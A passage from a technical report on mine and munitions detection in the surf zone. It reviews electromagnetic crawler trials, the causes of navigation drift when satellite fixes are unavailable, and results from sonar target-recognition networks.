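Breaking waves over 2.2 m high and winds above 30 knots prevented full coverage. The crawler made single passes over some of the objects, and White River reported a detection probability of 100% with a typical position error of about 30 cm. The executive summary does not give the number of objects the sled crossed, and the 100% can only apply to objects it reached. Signals from objects in the surf were relatively weak, which Schultz attributed to waves burying the objects deeper than planned. The team did not collect enough data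 there to test classification.

The crawler also searched a grid in the neighbouring Currituck Sound, in sheltered water 1.4 to 2.6 m deep. It detected all 16 objects and located 14 of them to within 50 cm. With a sample this small, the true detection rate could be as low as 83% at the 95% confidence level. White River placed the objects and scored the results itself. The survey also detected a great deal of other metal.

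The later SERDP-ESTCP project summary describes surveys that fully covered surf-zone target areas and detected every test object, again with errors under 30 cm. White River thought classification might remove 50 to 75% of the clutter, but it had few munitions to test this on and even fewer clutter objects.

Independent analysts had already scored a land version of the sensor at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The land version detected 99% of the munitions while rejecting more than half the clutter, and its position errors were within 3 cm. The surf system's position errors were about ten times as large.

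### Blind trials in Sequim Bay

SERDP and ESTCP have run blind trials in Sequim Bay, a sheltered inlet in Washington State with an average depth of about 20 m. A separate team places inert munitions and clutter on or under the seabed. The survey team practises on a line of known objects, then searches an area where it does not know the objects' positions and submits a list of suspected munitions. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, compares the list with the true positions.

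A boat towed the UltraTEMA-4 over the site in 2022, once close to the seabed and once higher up. Acoustic positioning tracked the sensor relative to the boat, with an uncertainty of under 50 cm, according to Billings. Shubitidze, Orman-Kollmar and Shamatava analysed both surveys in *Innovative Background Noise Removal Technique for Underwater Target Detection and Classification*. They listed 45 objects from the low survey as munitions, 35 correctly and 6 as false positives. They listed 51 from the high survey, 35 correctly and 12 as false positives. The scorers excluded the other four objects on each list because they had drifted from their original positions.

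Raising the sensor doubled the false positives without adding any correct calls. The published summary omits the number of munitions in the blind area, so readers cannot calculate a probability of detection from these figures.

On the practice line, a 60 mm mortar shell was harder to identify when the sensor was farther away. With the sensor 0.5 to 0.75 m above the seabed, the software matched the shell to the correct size with a score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. At 1 to 1.25 m, the best match was a 66 mm munition, with a score of 0.650. Larger shells still matched well at the greater height. A strong match can still be a false alarm, as when a scuba tank matched a 90 mm shell with a score of 0.990 in the lower survey.

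Someone must also decide how far down the ranked list divers should investigate. In Billings's results from the low survey, the list had six false positives at the cut-off the analysts chose and three at the best possible cut-off, which they could not have known in advance.

*Results from an Informal Demonstration of a Buried-UXO Detection, Classification, Geo-Location System* (Williams, Marston and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier trial, in 2020, that used sonar instead. The team correctly detected and classified seven of nine munitions, with two false alarms. Both misses were 81 mm mortar shells. The towed sonar took GPS fixes at the surface before and after each run, and its positions were accurate to about 2.5 m.

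The table compares the conditions and results of these trials.

| Trial | Water | Positioning and link | Who scored it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck, electromagnetic, 2016 | 0–2 m, breaking waves | RTK-GPS on a mast; fibre-optic tether | Sensor maker | All objects the sled crossed detected; classification untested |
| Currituck Sound, electromagnetic, 2016 | 1.4–2.6 m, sheltered | RTK-GPS on a mast; fibre-optic tether | Sensor maker | 16 of 16 detected |
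| Sequim Bay, sonar, 2020 | About 20 m on average, sheltered | GPS fixes at the surface, inertial navigation below; towed by a ship | Independent, blind | 7 of 9 found and classified; 2 false alarms |
| Sequim Bay, electromagnetic, 2022 | About 20 m on average, sheltered | Acoustic positioning; towed by a boat | Independent, blind | Low pass: 35 correct, 6 false; high pass: 35 correct, 12 false |
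| Reid State Park, electromagnetic, 2026 | Surf and beach, depth unpublished | RTK-GPS; link unpublished | Unpublished | No detection figures |

None of the blind trials took place in breaking waves, and they relied on a crewed vessel to tow the sensor and help fix its position. They are evidence that electromagnetic classification can work under water, but an autonomous crawler in the surf has to cope with both waves and worse positioning.

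The US accreditation programme for classification sensors on land has no marine equivalent, according to SERDP and ESTCP. Each marine demonstration therefore has to set much of its own standard. Even keeping known test objects in place can be difficult. In *Shallow Underwater Advanced Geophysical Classification Survey*, Mataitis, Saville and colleagues had to revise their quality targets during a 2024 survey of more than 150 acres of shallow tidal water, partly because test objects were difficult to use there over several months. White River's next crawler demonstration, at the former Navy range at Vieques in Puerto Rico, is due to finish in 2027.

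### From thousands of signals to a list of places to dig

Working sites can contain far more metal than a test grid. In September 2024 the UltraTEMA-4 surveyed a harbour at the Coast Guard's base in Kodiak, Alaska, where Marines later tried their crawler. Funk, Gamey and colleagues reported 4,700 raw anomalies in 5.2 acres (2.1 hectares) in *Live-Site Survey with the UltraTEMA-4*. Analysis reduced these to 613 places to dig, more than half of them in areas so crowded with metal that the signals overlapped.

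At the same density, the illustrative lane would contain about 11,000 anomalies, and about 1,500 places would still need digging after classification. Most beaches probably have less metal than a harbour beside an old pier, but the example shows why detection alone is of limited use to a force with an hour or two to open a lane.

SERDP and ESTCP describe a neural network that detected every munition in field data from Sequim Bay, classified more than 90% as the correct type and rejected 70% of the clutter. Once trained, it could produce results while a survey is under way. However, its developers had to add background noise from the Sequim Bay survey to the simulated training data. A crawler arriving at an unfamiliar beach would have no such recording, and the noise in the surf might be different.

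### The claim of 18 square kilometres

Greensea had announced a much larger survey in 2023. According to the company's press release, published in ECO Magazine as *Greensea Demonstrates Successful UXO Survey to Locate Buried Munitions*, a Bayonet 250 towing White River's sensor covered 18 square kilometres in eight days, in water up to 10 feet (3 m) deep and waves of 4 to 6 feet (1.2 to 1.8 m). Unmanned Systems Technology's *Successful UXO Survey Completed with Bayonet Autonomous UGV* (2023) and Shephard Media's *Greensea demos robotic vehicle to locate buried munitions in the surf zone* repeated the 18-square-kilometre figure.

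The vehicle could not have covered those 18 square kilometres in eight days with a sled of ordinary width. Driving nonstop at 1.5 knots, it would travel about 530 km, so the sled would have to sweep a strip about 34 m wide. A 2 m sled would cover about 1 square kilometre, even with no overlap between passes. If the vehicle drove six hours a day, roughly one battery charge, the sled would cover about 0.27 square kilometres.

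At the Maine crawler's pace of 1.6 acres a day, 18 square kilometres would take more than seven years. Faster systems would also have difficulty matching the claim. Brown estimated that a sonar moving at 3 to 4 knots, with passes 5 to 10 m apart, needs at least about a day per square kilometre.

One possible explanation is a mistake in the units. The crawler could easily have driven 18 km in eight days, and surveying 18 acres would mean 2.25 acres a day, close to the pace in Maine. Greensea does not appear to have published a correction.

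The company also said that the sensor could detect and classify objects buried up to 3 m deep, depending on their material, but it did not specify their size. That depth might be possible for a large bomb, but the Sequim Bay results make it implausible for a small mortar shell. The announcement does not include the number of objects present, found or missed, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate for any depth.

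## Navigation trials: locating an object without satellite fixes

The crawlers in Maine and North Carolina got their positions from RTK-GPS. When GPS is jammed or the water is too deep for an antenna mast, a vehicle has to estimate its position from its own sensors. The error depends heavily on the equipment and the water. One manufacturer reports an error of 1.8 m after 35 km, while a crawler relying on its tracks to estimate its position in modest surf would have been off by about 78 m after ten minutes.

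### How a vehicle estimates its position

In dead reckoning, a vehicle moving at speed v on heading ψ, measured clockwise from north, changes its position over a short time Δt by

Δnorth = v · cos ψ · Δt

Δeast = v · sin ψ · Δt

Without satellite fixes, the vehicle needs good measurements of speed and heading. Depth is easier to measure because a pressure sensor measures it directly and the error does not build up, although passing waves make the reading fluctuate.

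Inertial sensors can partly replace satellite fixes. Accelerometers measure acceleration, and gyroscopes measure rotation. However, acceleration must be integrated twice to give distance, so a constant accelerometer error b becomes a position error of ½bt² after time t. An error of one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity produces a position error of 18 m after one minute and 440 m after five.

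Most underwater vehicles therefore also carry a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed over the seabed with sound. The log sends pulses down in several angled beams, and the vehicle's motion shifts the frequency of the echoes. For a beam tilted forward by an angle θ from the vertical, the shift is roughly 2fv · sin θ / c, where f is the transmitted frequency, v is the vehicle's speed and c is the speed of sound. At the Bayonet's speed of 0.77 m per second, a 600 kHz log with beams tilted by 30 degrees would measure a shift of about 310 Hz.

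The Doppler velocity log (DVL) needs calibration, which normally uses satellite positions. *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need them, because a vehicle under jamming would otherwise have to use uncalibrated speeds.

A crawler can also count the turns of its drive wheels, but this measures speed over the ground only while the tracks grip. Heading is even more sensitive to slip. If the tracks are a distance W apart and run at speeds v₁ and v₂, the crawler should turn at (v₁ − v₂)/W radians per second. With tracks 1.2 m apart, 5% slip on one side at 0.77 m per second causes an error of 1.8 degrees per second in the calculated turn rate. Designers therefore add other heading sensors. The early surf crawler from the Office of Naval Research combined its wheel counts with a compass, a gyroscope and GPS. A compass does not drift, but steel and electric motors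 can deflect it.

### How small errors grow

On a straight run of length d that lasts t seconds, the main position errors are approximately

along the track: s · d + b · t

across the track: d · sin δ

where s is the proportional error in speed, b is a constant error in speed and δ is the heading error. If a gyroscope drifts steadily, δ also increases, and the sideways error grows with the square of time.

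*Increasing Navigation Effectiveness in GPS Denied Environments Using Through-the-Sensor SAS Techniques* (Connors, Hunter and Dillon, 2019) modelled a mine-hunting vehicle with a good Doppler log and gyrocompass. The first four rows of the table apply the paper's error values to one pass along the illustrative 1,000 m lane, which takes about 22 minutes at 0.77 m per second. The calculation treats each error except the random noise as constant. The last two rows show larger heading errors for comparison.

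| Source of error | Typical size | Position error after 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in speed | 5 mm per second, with one reading a second | 0.2 m |
| Constant error in speed | 1 mm per second | 1.3 m |
| Proportional error in speed | 0.2% | 2 m |
| Heading from a good gyrocompass | 0.03 degrees | 0.5 m |
| Heading from a poor compass | 1 degree | 17 m |
| Heading from a badly disturbed compass | 5 degrees | 87 m |

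If the first four errors are independent, they combine to about 2.4 m. Random noise contributes little because successive errors mostly cancel, whereas a constant error keeps adding up.

Some errors also cancel when the vehicle turns round, which can make a trial look better than it was. If the speed log reads 2% high, the far end of the lane is plotted 20 m too far away. This error disappears by the time the vehicle returns to its start, but the recorded position of any mine at the far end is still 20 m out. Trial reports should therefore give the largest error during a mission as well as the error at the end.

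### Combining the sensors

A Kalman filter is the usual way to combine the measurements. It first predicts the vehicle's new position from its last position and motion, and increases the estimated uncertainty. When another measurement arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P and R are the variances (squared typical errors) of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction has a typical error of 5 m and a satellite fix has one of 3 m, K is 25/34, or about 0.74. The estimate moves about three quarters of the way from the prediction to the fix, and its typical error falls to 2.6 m.

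The filter's result depends on the error sizes its designers supply. If the tracks slip more than the designers allowed for, the filter gives the wheel counts too much weight and calculates a wrong position with a small uncertainty. Naik (2026), in *Underwater Dead Reckoning with Deployable Situation-Triggered Covariance Scheduling*, changed the assumed errors to suit the vehicle's situation and found a modest but consistent improvement. In the surf, a similar filter could give the wheel counts less weight whenever the inertial sensors detect a wave lifting the vehicle.

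### Trials outside the surf

Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (*Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, 2026) tested a small uncrewed submarine called ALPHA in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island. It carried an inexpensive Doppler log, inertial sensors and a pressure sensor, and surfaced periodically for GPS fixes. On three test missions of 140 to 285 m, its dead reckoning drifted by about 100 m per hour on average, or 5 to 10% of the distance travelled. At that percentage, it would drift 50 to 100 m on one pass of the illustrative lane, which is at least the lane's width.

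The team mainly wanted to know what happens when the log cannot detect the seabed, for example over soft mud. They trained small neural networks on about 25 minutes of data to estimate speed from the vehicle's movements, thruster commands and battery readings. The networks gave better positions than the log on the two missions with stronger currents and worse ones on the third. Zhou and colleagues suspected that currents, which averaged up to 5 cm per second, had affected the log. But speed measured over the seabed already includes any drift caused by the current, so another error may have contributed.

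The comparison also has a weakness, shared by many underwater trials, in that nobody could observe the vehicle's true position while it was submerged. The team reconstructed it by adjusting the log's track to fit the GPS fixes, which had errors of their own. The networks also had no direct measurement of the current. In surf with a current of 1 m per second, a speed estimate that ignored the current could make the estimated position wrong by 60 m after a minute.

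Better equipment can greatly reduce drift. Marine Technology Magazine (2021) published a manufacturer's result for SPRINT-Nav, which combines its sensors in one factory-calibrated unit. The error over 35 km was 1.8 m, or about 0.005% of the distance. ALPHA's drift was at least a thousand times larger as a share of distance. The SPRINT-Nav error was measured against RTK-GPS, which needs an antenna above the water, so the unit was probably on a boat and would have moved more steadily than a crawler in breaking waves.

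SEABER's MARVEL is a submarine intended for beaches, 12 cm in diameter, that one person can launch from an inflatable boat. According to the manufacturer's account in Marine Technology News' *SEABER MARVEL Micro-AUV Maps Beach for Littoral Reconnaissance* (2026), it mapped a beach approach of 300 by 150 m in about 30 minutes, making three passes 40 m apart and producing a three-dimensional model of the seabed. The company says the vehicle works in depths of 0 to 40 m, but does not give the depth, wave height or position error for this test.

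SEABER says that in water 40 to 250 m deep, the Doppler log can lose the seabed, and the position estimate then drifts. Operators can send acoustic fixes from a surface platform, but this requires another vessel and makes the mission easier to detect. The company lists acoustic techniques for the surf zone as future work. The 30-minute survey is therefore evidence that a very small vehicle can map a calm approach quickly, but not that it can locate a mine among breaking waves.

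### What happens to navigation in the surf

Swimming vehicles have often stopped short of the surf. Rutgers' *REMUS Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* gives the design depth of REMUS, a widely used small survey submarine, as 3 to 12 m, which the Navy calls very shallow water. Evidence from inside the surf comes mainly from crawlers, which drive along the seabed.

US Army researchers drove a Bayonet 350 crawler through the surf at Duck, North Carolina, in 2021 and 2022, from the beach to a depth of about 3 m and in waves under 1 m high. The crawler had RTK-GPS on a 5 m mast and a radio link to the shore, so the researchers could compare its true speed with the speed calculated from the motion of its tracks. The calculated speed stayed between about 0.6 and 0.74 m per second while the true speed ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 m per second, and the two had little relation.

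The average difference was 13 cm per second. Over ten minutes, this would put the crawler about 78 m from its intended end point, an error of roughly a fifth of the distance. Over one pass of the illustrative lane, the error would be about 170 m. With satellite positioning, the same crawler repeated a programmed route ten times and usually stayed within a metre of it. The crawler therefore needed the mast to produce a map that could be used to find anything again.

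In waves, the tracks' slip changes from moment to moment as the water lifts the vehicle, pushes it forward and drags it back. If the tracks always slipped by 10%, software could correct for it by reducing every distance by 10%, but a fixed correction doesn't work when the slip varies. Turning adds more slip. Nagatani, Endo and Yoshida noted in *Improvement of the Odometry Accuracy of a Crawler Vehicle* that tracked vehicles always slip on curved paths, even on land.

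In *Characterization Parameters and Model Evaluation*, Fitzgerald of the Naval Postgraduate School studied wheel slip on a surf-zone robot during beach runs of up to 80 m. A SERDP-ESTCP project planned to measure traction and sinking in waves and compare them with computer models. Later work would turn the results into curves showing how wave height, seabed type and vehicle weight affect navigation. Operators could use these curves to judge when a crawler's wheel counts are worth using.

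A Doppler log would not be affected by track slip, but bubbles absorb and scatter its beams. ESTCP, the programme that funded the SurfROVer tests, reports that a 450 kHz sonar on a sled at Duck recorded echoes from bubbles near the shore. Many Doppler logs use similar frequencies. Sand that moves with each wave may also give a false speed, because the log measures motion relative to whatever reflects the sound. Many logs also need more space above the seabed than a low crawler provides.

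In *Advancing Subsea Robotics with Bayonet AUGVs and IQNS*, the manufacturer Greensea IQ promises "unmatched precision" from its Bayonet 250 with or without GPS, but gives no position error. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report the position error of a crawler that crossed breaking waves without satellite fixes.

| Vehicle or system | Conditions | How it navigated | Reported error |
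|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINT-Nav | 35 km; antenna above water for comparison | Inertial sensors and Doppler log | 1.8 m, or 0.005% of distance |
| ALPHA | Narragansett Bay; missions of 140–285 m | Low-cost inertial sensors and Doppler log | 5–10% of distance |
| MARVEL | Beach approach of 300 × 150 m; waves unpublished | Inertial sensors and Doppler log | Unpublished |
| Bayonet 350 | Surf to 3 m deep; waves under 1 m | Track speed, compared with RTK-GPS | 13 cm per second, or about 78 m in ten minutes |

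### Acoustic beacons

Acoustic beacons can replace satellites over a small area. A vehicle measures how long a beacon's signal takes to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 m per second, to get the distance. From its distances to several beacons in known positions, the vehicle can calculate its location. An alternative, ultra-short baseline positioning, uses a group of closely spaced receivers to measure direction as well as distance, so one beacon is enough.

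The same bearing error causes a larger position error at greater distances. At 100 m, a 3-degree error displaces the position by about 5 m. ESTCP considered bearing errors above about 3 degrees too large for munitions work. It put the accuracy of ultra-short baseline positioning at about 1 m in water less than 25 m deep, but said larger errors were typical.

Laying the beacons under fire is a separate problem. In *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation*, Albore, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) proposed that aerial or surface drones drop them in advance. Submarines would then follow the beacons from deep water to a beach without surfacing. Each beacon would have a range of up to 2,000 m, and a submarine would circle it to refine its position. If a beacon's signal did not arrive when expected, software would make a new plan.

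The team demonstrated the planning software on a computer map of the Sardinian coast, with simplified ocean conditions. The plan still needs accurate beacon positions, so jamming could affect the drone that lays them. Currents could then move the beacons. If one drags 10 m along the seabed, a vehicle homing on it may end up 10 m from the intended point.

Shallow water causes further errors because sound reflects from the surface and the bottom. If a beacon and a receiver are 100 m apart at mid-depth in 2 m of water, the surface reflection travels only about 2 cm farther than the direct signal, so the two overlap and may partly cancel. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) tested a different system in shallow water and found that surface waves, air bubbles and thruster noise interfered with its signals. Correcting for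 reflections did not remove all the errors.

Breaking waves can block sound, so a beacon offshore is of little use to a crawler on the beach side of the breakers. A beacon placed among the breakers is likely to move or become buried.

### Maps, landmarks and other vehicles

A vehicle can also compare its sonar images or depth readings with a stored map. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) notes that this requires a detailed, up-to-date map and may fail on a flat seabed. The surf zone often has sandbars that can be matched to the map, but a storm can rearrange them within a day.

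Depth alone can give a rough distance from shore on an evenly sloping beach. But if the bed rises 1 m for every 50 m, a 20 cm error in the tide or the map moves the estimated position by 10 m. Depth also gives no information about position along the beach.

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) needs no prior map. The vehicle records distinctive objects and uses them to correct its position estimate when it passes them again. This corrects the estimate only relative to the vehicle's own map, so any error in the starting position remains. The software can also match a rock to a similar one recorded elsewhere, which introduces a new error.

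Connors and colleagues studied a related method that compares detailed sonar signals from two passes over the same seabed and does not need distinctive landmarks. Without corrections, the position error in 10,000 simulated missions grew without limit, and the vehicle would eventually have been unable to find the objects again. Changing the order of the passes let it recheck its position regularly but made it travel slightly farther. The method assumes that the seabed returns nearly the same sound each time, which moving sand and bubbles make unlikely in the surf.

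*BRINA* (2026) estimates motion from the seabed's edge in forward-looking sonar images. Its simulated submarine had a target height of 20 m above the bottom, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in the surf.

A vehicle without satellite positioning can get a fix from another vehicle. In the sea trial of *Raspi²USBL* (2025), a surface vessel with satellite positioning tracked a submarine by sound in real time. The submarine would have to receive that fix to navigate by it, and the fix would include the vessel's own position error. *AUSLUN* (2026) instead uses a hovering aerial drone as a fixed reference point for a surface boat without satellite navigation. The boat's position depends on a data link to the drone, which jamming could break. A submerged crawler would also need an antenna or a relay.

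### Jamming and false fixes

If jamming prevents a fix, the vehicle can continue by dead reckoning until its estimated error reaches a limit that operators set before launch. With a limit of 5 m, a vehicle with the good Doppler log and gyrocompass in the earlier example could travel about 2 km, while a crawler with the average speed error measured at Duck would reach the limit in 38 seconds. The error estimate has to reflect conditions in the surf, or the vehicle will continue long after its records have become unreliable.

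A false fix is harder to handle than no fix because it can look genuine. The navigation filter can compare each fix with the position it predicted. If the prediction is typically off by 5 m and a genuine fix by 3 m, the two typically differ by √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 m. A rule that rejects any fix more than three times that distance from the prediction, or about 17.5 m, would exclude one 20 m away.

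After a long run, the prediction might have a typical error of 30 m. The same rule would then accept any fix within about 90 m of the predicted position, and the filter would shift the position by almost the full 20 m error in the fix. The test is therefore weakest after long runs, when a fix matters most. An attacker could also pass the test with a series of small shifts, each within the limit.

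A receiver can also check the signal itself for sudden changes in strength or timing, which can reveal a false transmission. With two or more antennas, it can measure whether signals arrive from different parts of the sky, as genuine ones do, or all from one direction, as they do from a single spoofing transmitter. Encryption makes signals harder to forge, but an attacker may still record genuine ones and rebroadcast them after a delay.

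Crawlers can also compare positions with each other. If two vehicles known to be 50 m apart report the same position, one transmitter may be sending false signals to both. At launch, operators can check the reported position against a surveyed marker on a ship or shore. This would catch the 20 m shift in the starting point that left part of the illustrative lane unsearched.

Bad GPS fixes can occur without an attack. Zhou and colleagues recorded some stray GPS positions when ALPHA surfaced, and a wave over the antenna can interrupt reception. A cautious design would have the vehicle store a suspect fix without using it, increase its estimated uncertainty and save the raw sensor data so that analysts could recalculate the track after recovery.

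### Returning to the wrong object

A position error matters most when other objects are nearby. The illustrative lane has 0.01 clutter objects per square metre, so a circle of radius r contains on average 0.01 × πr² of them, or about 0.8 for a radius of 5 m and 3 for a radius of 10 m.

Suppose a second vehicle goes to the recorded position and investigates the nearest object. If the mine is r metres from that position and the clutter lies at random, the chance that the mine is the nearest object is e^(−0.01πr²). The last column of the table assumes that the second vehicle always recognises the mine and rejects 95% of clutter.

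| Distance from recorded position to mine | Average number of clutter objects closer than the mine | Chance the nearest object is the mine | Chance if the vehicle rejects 95% of clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.1 | 88% | 99% |
| 5 m | 0.8 | 46% | 96% |
| 10 m | 3.1 | 4% | 85% |
| 20 m | 12.6 | Less than 0.1% | 53% |

Good classification makes returning to the wrong object much less likely, but the risk of at least one error grows with the number of mines. The first search of the lane marked nine mines on average. With the better classifier, the chance of returning to the correct object all nine times is 70% if each position is off by 5 m and 24% if each is off by 10 m. Both figures are probably optimistic, because two vehicles with similar software may mistake the same rock for a mine.

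The relevant error also includes the navigation errors of both vehicles. If each has an independent typical error of 3.5 m, the typical difference between their positions is about 5 m. Reports also need to define the error circle. Manufacturers often give the circular error probable, the radius that contains half of all errors. Under a common model, a search must extend to twice that radius to include the object 94% of the time. A circular error probable of 5 m therefore requires a search radius of 10 m, which would take in about three clutter objects.

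If the second vehicle destroys a rock instead of the mine, its crew may record the mine as neutralised. If it correctly identifies the rock, they may dismiss the contact as a false alarm. In both cases the mine stays in place, but the estimated residual risk falls. It would be safer to keep the contact open until the crew has evidence that the second vehicle found the original object, such as matching sonar images from both visits.

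A vehicle that stays with a suspected mine until someone decides what to do avoids the return journey, but it can't do other work while it waits and could be buried. A crawler could leave an acoustic marker instead, if the waves do not carry it away. A second vehicle sent to the mine could also compare the pattern of surrounding objects with the first vehicle's map. The distances between neighbouring objects may be accurate to a metre even when the whole map is 20 m out, so matching the patterns would show how far the map is shifted and in which direction. This works only if enough of the same objects are still visible when the second vehicle arrives.

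## Sonar recognition experiments and what happens on an unfamiliar seabed

A vehicle returning to a suspected mine can tolerate a larger position error if its software reliably tells mines from clutter. Researchers published several tests of such software on recorded sonar images in 2026, and the best networks recognised about nine in ten targets. However, no public experiment appears to have measured how far that figure falls on an unfamiliar seabed, and no public dataset of labelled sonar images appears to come from the surf zone.

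### How sonar makes an image

A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides of a vehicle. Each pulse spreads in a fan that is narrow along the direction of travel and wide from top to bottom. Echoes from nearby seabed return first, so plotting echo strength against time gives one line of an image. As the vehicle moves forward, successive lines build up the image.

The sonar's fan-shaped beam widens with distance, which blurs distant objects. Its width is roughly Rλ/D, where R is the distance, λ is the wavelength and D is the length of the sonar's array. At 450 kHz, an array half a metre long has a beam 7 cm wide at 10 m and 33 cm wide at 50 m. An artillery shell 15 cm across is twice the width of the beam at 10 m but less than half its width at 50 m.

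Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes from many successive pulses as if they came from one much longer array. This keeps resolution along the sonar's track the same at any distance. In *SCTD 3.0*, Zhang (2026) used a 240 kHz system that resolves details of 5 cm along the track and 2 cm across it.

To combine the echoes, the software must know the sonar's path precisely. At 240 kHz the wavelength is about 6 mm, so a sideways error of 1.6 mm changes the round trip by half a wavelength, and echoes that should add together cancel instead. Software can correct some of this error by comparing overlapping echoes from successive pulses, but the vehicle still has to move steadily.

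In both kinds of image, a mine on the seabed usually appears as a bright patch, or highlight, with a dark shadow behind it where no sound reached the bottom. If the sonar is at height H above a flat seabed and an object of height h lies at horizontal distance R, the shadow's length is

s = hR / (H − h)

A mine 50 cm high casts a shadow 3.3 m long if it lies 30 m from a sonar that is 5 m above the seabed. The shadow often reveals the object's shape better than the highlight does. A rock of the same height casts an equally long shadow, but usually with a less regular outline.

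### Training a network to recognise targets

Researchers train a neural network on small image patches that people have labelled as target or non-target. The network turns each patch into a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares the score with the label, calculates an error E and adjusts the network's parameters θ by a small step η in the direction that reduces it:

new θ = θ − η∇E

After many repetitions, the network can classify the training patches almost perfectly. It may have learned what mines look like, or it may have fitted accidental details of those images (overfitting). Researchers therefore test it on patches left out of training.

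A simpler detector often runs before the recognition network, picking out strong echoes and cutting a patch around each one. Test scores then cover only those patches. If the detector picks out 95% of the mines and the network recognises 92% of those, the whole system detects about 87%.

The experiments measure recall, the share of target patches that the network marks, and precision, the share of marked patches that are targets. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds. None of these measures gives the number of false alarms per square kilometre, which a search commander would need.

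### Large networks on synthetic aperture sonar

In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) tested whether larger networks perform better, using 500,000 image patches from three regions with different seabeds and ocean conditions. They trained each network on two regions and tested it on the third, repeating this for each region. This is much harder for a network than being tested on random images held back from the same surveys.

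Moore and colleagues discarded or duplicated non-target patches until each region had about 18,500 patches, with 30 non-targets for every 7 targets. That implies about 3,500 target patches per region, although one object may appear in several patches. They do not give the number of separate objects, the share that were real mines or the water depth.

The table shows some of their results, with two smaller networks from earlier sonar research as baselines.

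| Network | Parameters (millions) | Average precision | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCNN (baseline) | Under 1 | 55% | 71% |
| ResNet18 (baseline) | 11 | 57% | 70% |
| ViT-Large | 303 | 67% | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 80% | 88% |
| ResNeXt-152 | 58 | 90% | 90% |
| Swin-Base | 87 | 85% | 92% |

Larger versions of the same design usually scored higher, but design also mattered. ViT-Large did worse than ResNet-50 despite having more than twelve times as many parameters. Training the networks first on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, also helped. For Swin-Base, this raised average precision from 52% to 76%. Adding altered copies of the sonar images to the training data, along with other measures against overfitting, raised it to 85%.

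These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Moore and colleagues chose each network's settings using the same three regions on which they reported its results. The best F1 also depends on using the threshold that worked best on the test images, but a crew at a new beach would have to set the threshold without knowing which contacts were mines.

The high proportion of targets also raises precision. If Swin-Base had precision and recall of 92% each, it would have marked about 1.9% of the non-targets. In the illustrative lane, with 10 mines and 500 clutter objects, the same network would mark about nine mines and nine clutter objects, so precision would fall to about 50%. In Moore and colleagues' separate validation set, which had 159 non-targets for every target, precision would be about 24%.

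### Mine-JEPA on side-scan images

Labelled sonar images are scarce, so Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mine-JEPA*, first trained a network on images without labels. Their software made four altered views of each patch, for example by rotating it slightly or changing its brightness. It then trained the network to represent all four in a similar way, by minimising

(1 − w) · (difference between views) + w · (departure from a normal distribution)

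with w set to 0.1. Without the second term, the network could make the difference zero by representing every patch identically. After this stage, the researchers trained the network on a small set of labelled patches.

Kwon and colleagues used a public dataset of 1,170 images from surveys by an uncrewed submarine. Only 304 images contain labelled objects, of which 437 are mine-like contacts, which may not all be mines, and 231 are other objects. They used 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

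This left 706 training patches and 86 test patches for classifying contacts as mine-like or not. Mine-JEPA reached an F1 of 0.935 and recognised about 91% of the mine-like contacts. DINOv3, a general image model trained on 1.7 billion images, reached 0.922 and 88%. On the harder task of also separating other objects from bare seabed, Mine-JEPA scored 0.820 and DINOv3 0.810. A network of the same kind pretrained only on ImageNet scored 0.739, and one with no pretraining scored 0.557.

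The lead over DINOv3 is small for a test of this size. If the test set contained a tenth of the mine-like contacts, it had about 44, and the difference between 88% and 91% is one or two contacts. With 40 correct out of 44, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

The false alarm rate is even less certain, because the test had roughly 42 patches without a mine-like contact. Even if the network had classified all of them correctly, its true false alarm rate could have been as high as 7%, or about 35 false contacts in the illustrative lane.

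Kwon and colleagues did not split the images by site, so the test may have included seabed that also appeared in training. The unlabelled training used all 1,170 images, including the test images. The experiment did not cover other sonars or a search of complete images, and the paper gives no water depth. The result on computing power may be more secure. A version with 5.5 million parameters, about a quarter as many as DINOv3, performed almost as well as the larger one, so a small vehicle could probably run it onboard.

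### SCTD 3.0

Zhang's dataset addresses the shortage of varied images. It contains more than 10,000 synthetic aperture sonar images, recorded from 2023 onward by a sonar towed behind an uncrewed boat. The surveys covered mud, sand, gravel and rock. Most targets are simple shapes such as spheres, cylinders and cones, made of metal, plastic or fibreglass. The images also show divers, schools of fish and sea anchors, but Zhang lists no mines.

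Zhang trained a standard object detector, YOLOv26, separately on images from 240 kHz and 450 kHz sonar. Zhang reports the split between training, validation and test images as 70/20/10 in one part of the paper and 70/15/15 in another. Each split used images from a single frequency. Zhang did not compare YOLOv26 with another detector or report false alarms per unit of area.

At 240 kHz, the average precision across all target types was 71%, where a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Metal cones scored 98% and rings 90%, but spheres scored only 42%. Zhang attributed the spheres' low score to their blurred shadows and their tendency to sink into the sand.

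At 450 kHz, the detector scored 87% on ordinary cylinders but 36% on the metal cylinders labelled as resonant. It mistook 52% of these metal cylinders for background. This figure is uncertain because there were only 39 examples, but many sea mines are metal cylinders, and this kind of error would leave them unmarked. Confusing a cylinder with a cone would matter much less, since a crew would still investigate the contact.

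### Training at one site and testing at another

To measure the effect of a new seabed, researchers would train a network on images from one site, then test it on unused images from that site and on images from another. They would keep the threshold fixed and use similar targets and amounts of clutter in both tests. The effect would be the drop in detection rate from the first site to the second. As of early December 2026, no public experiment appears to report this for mines.

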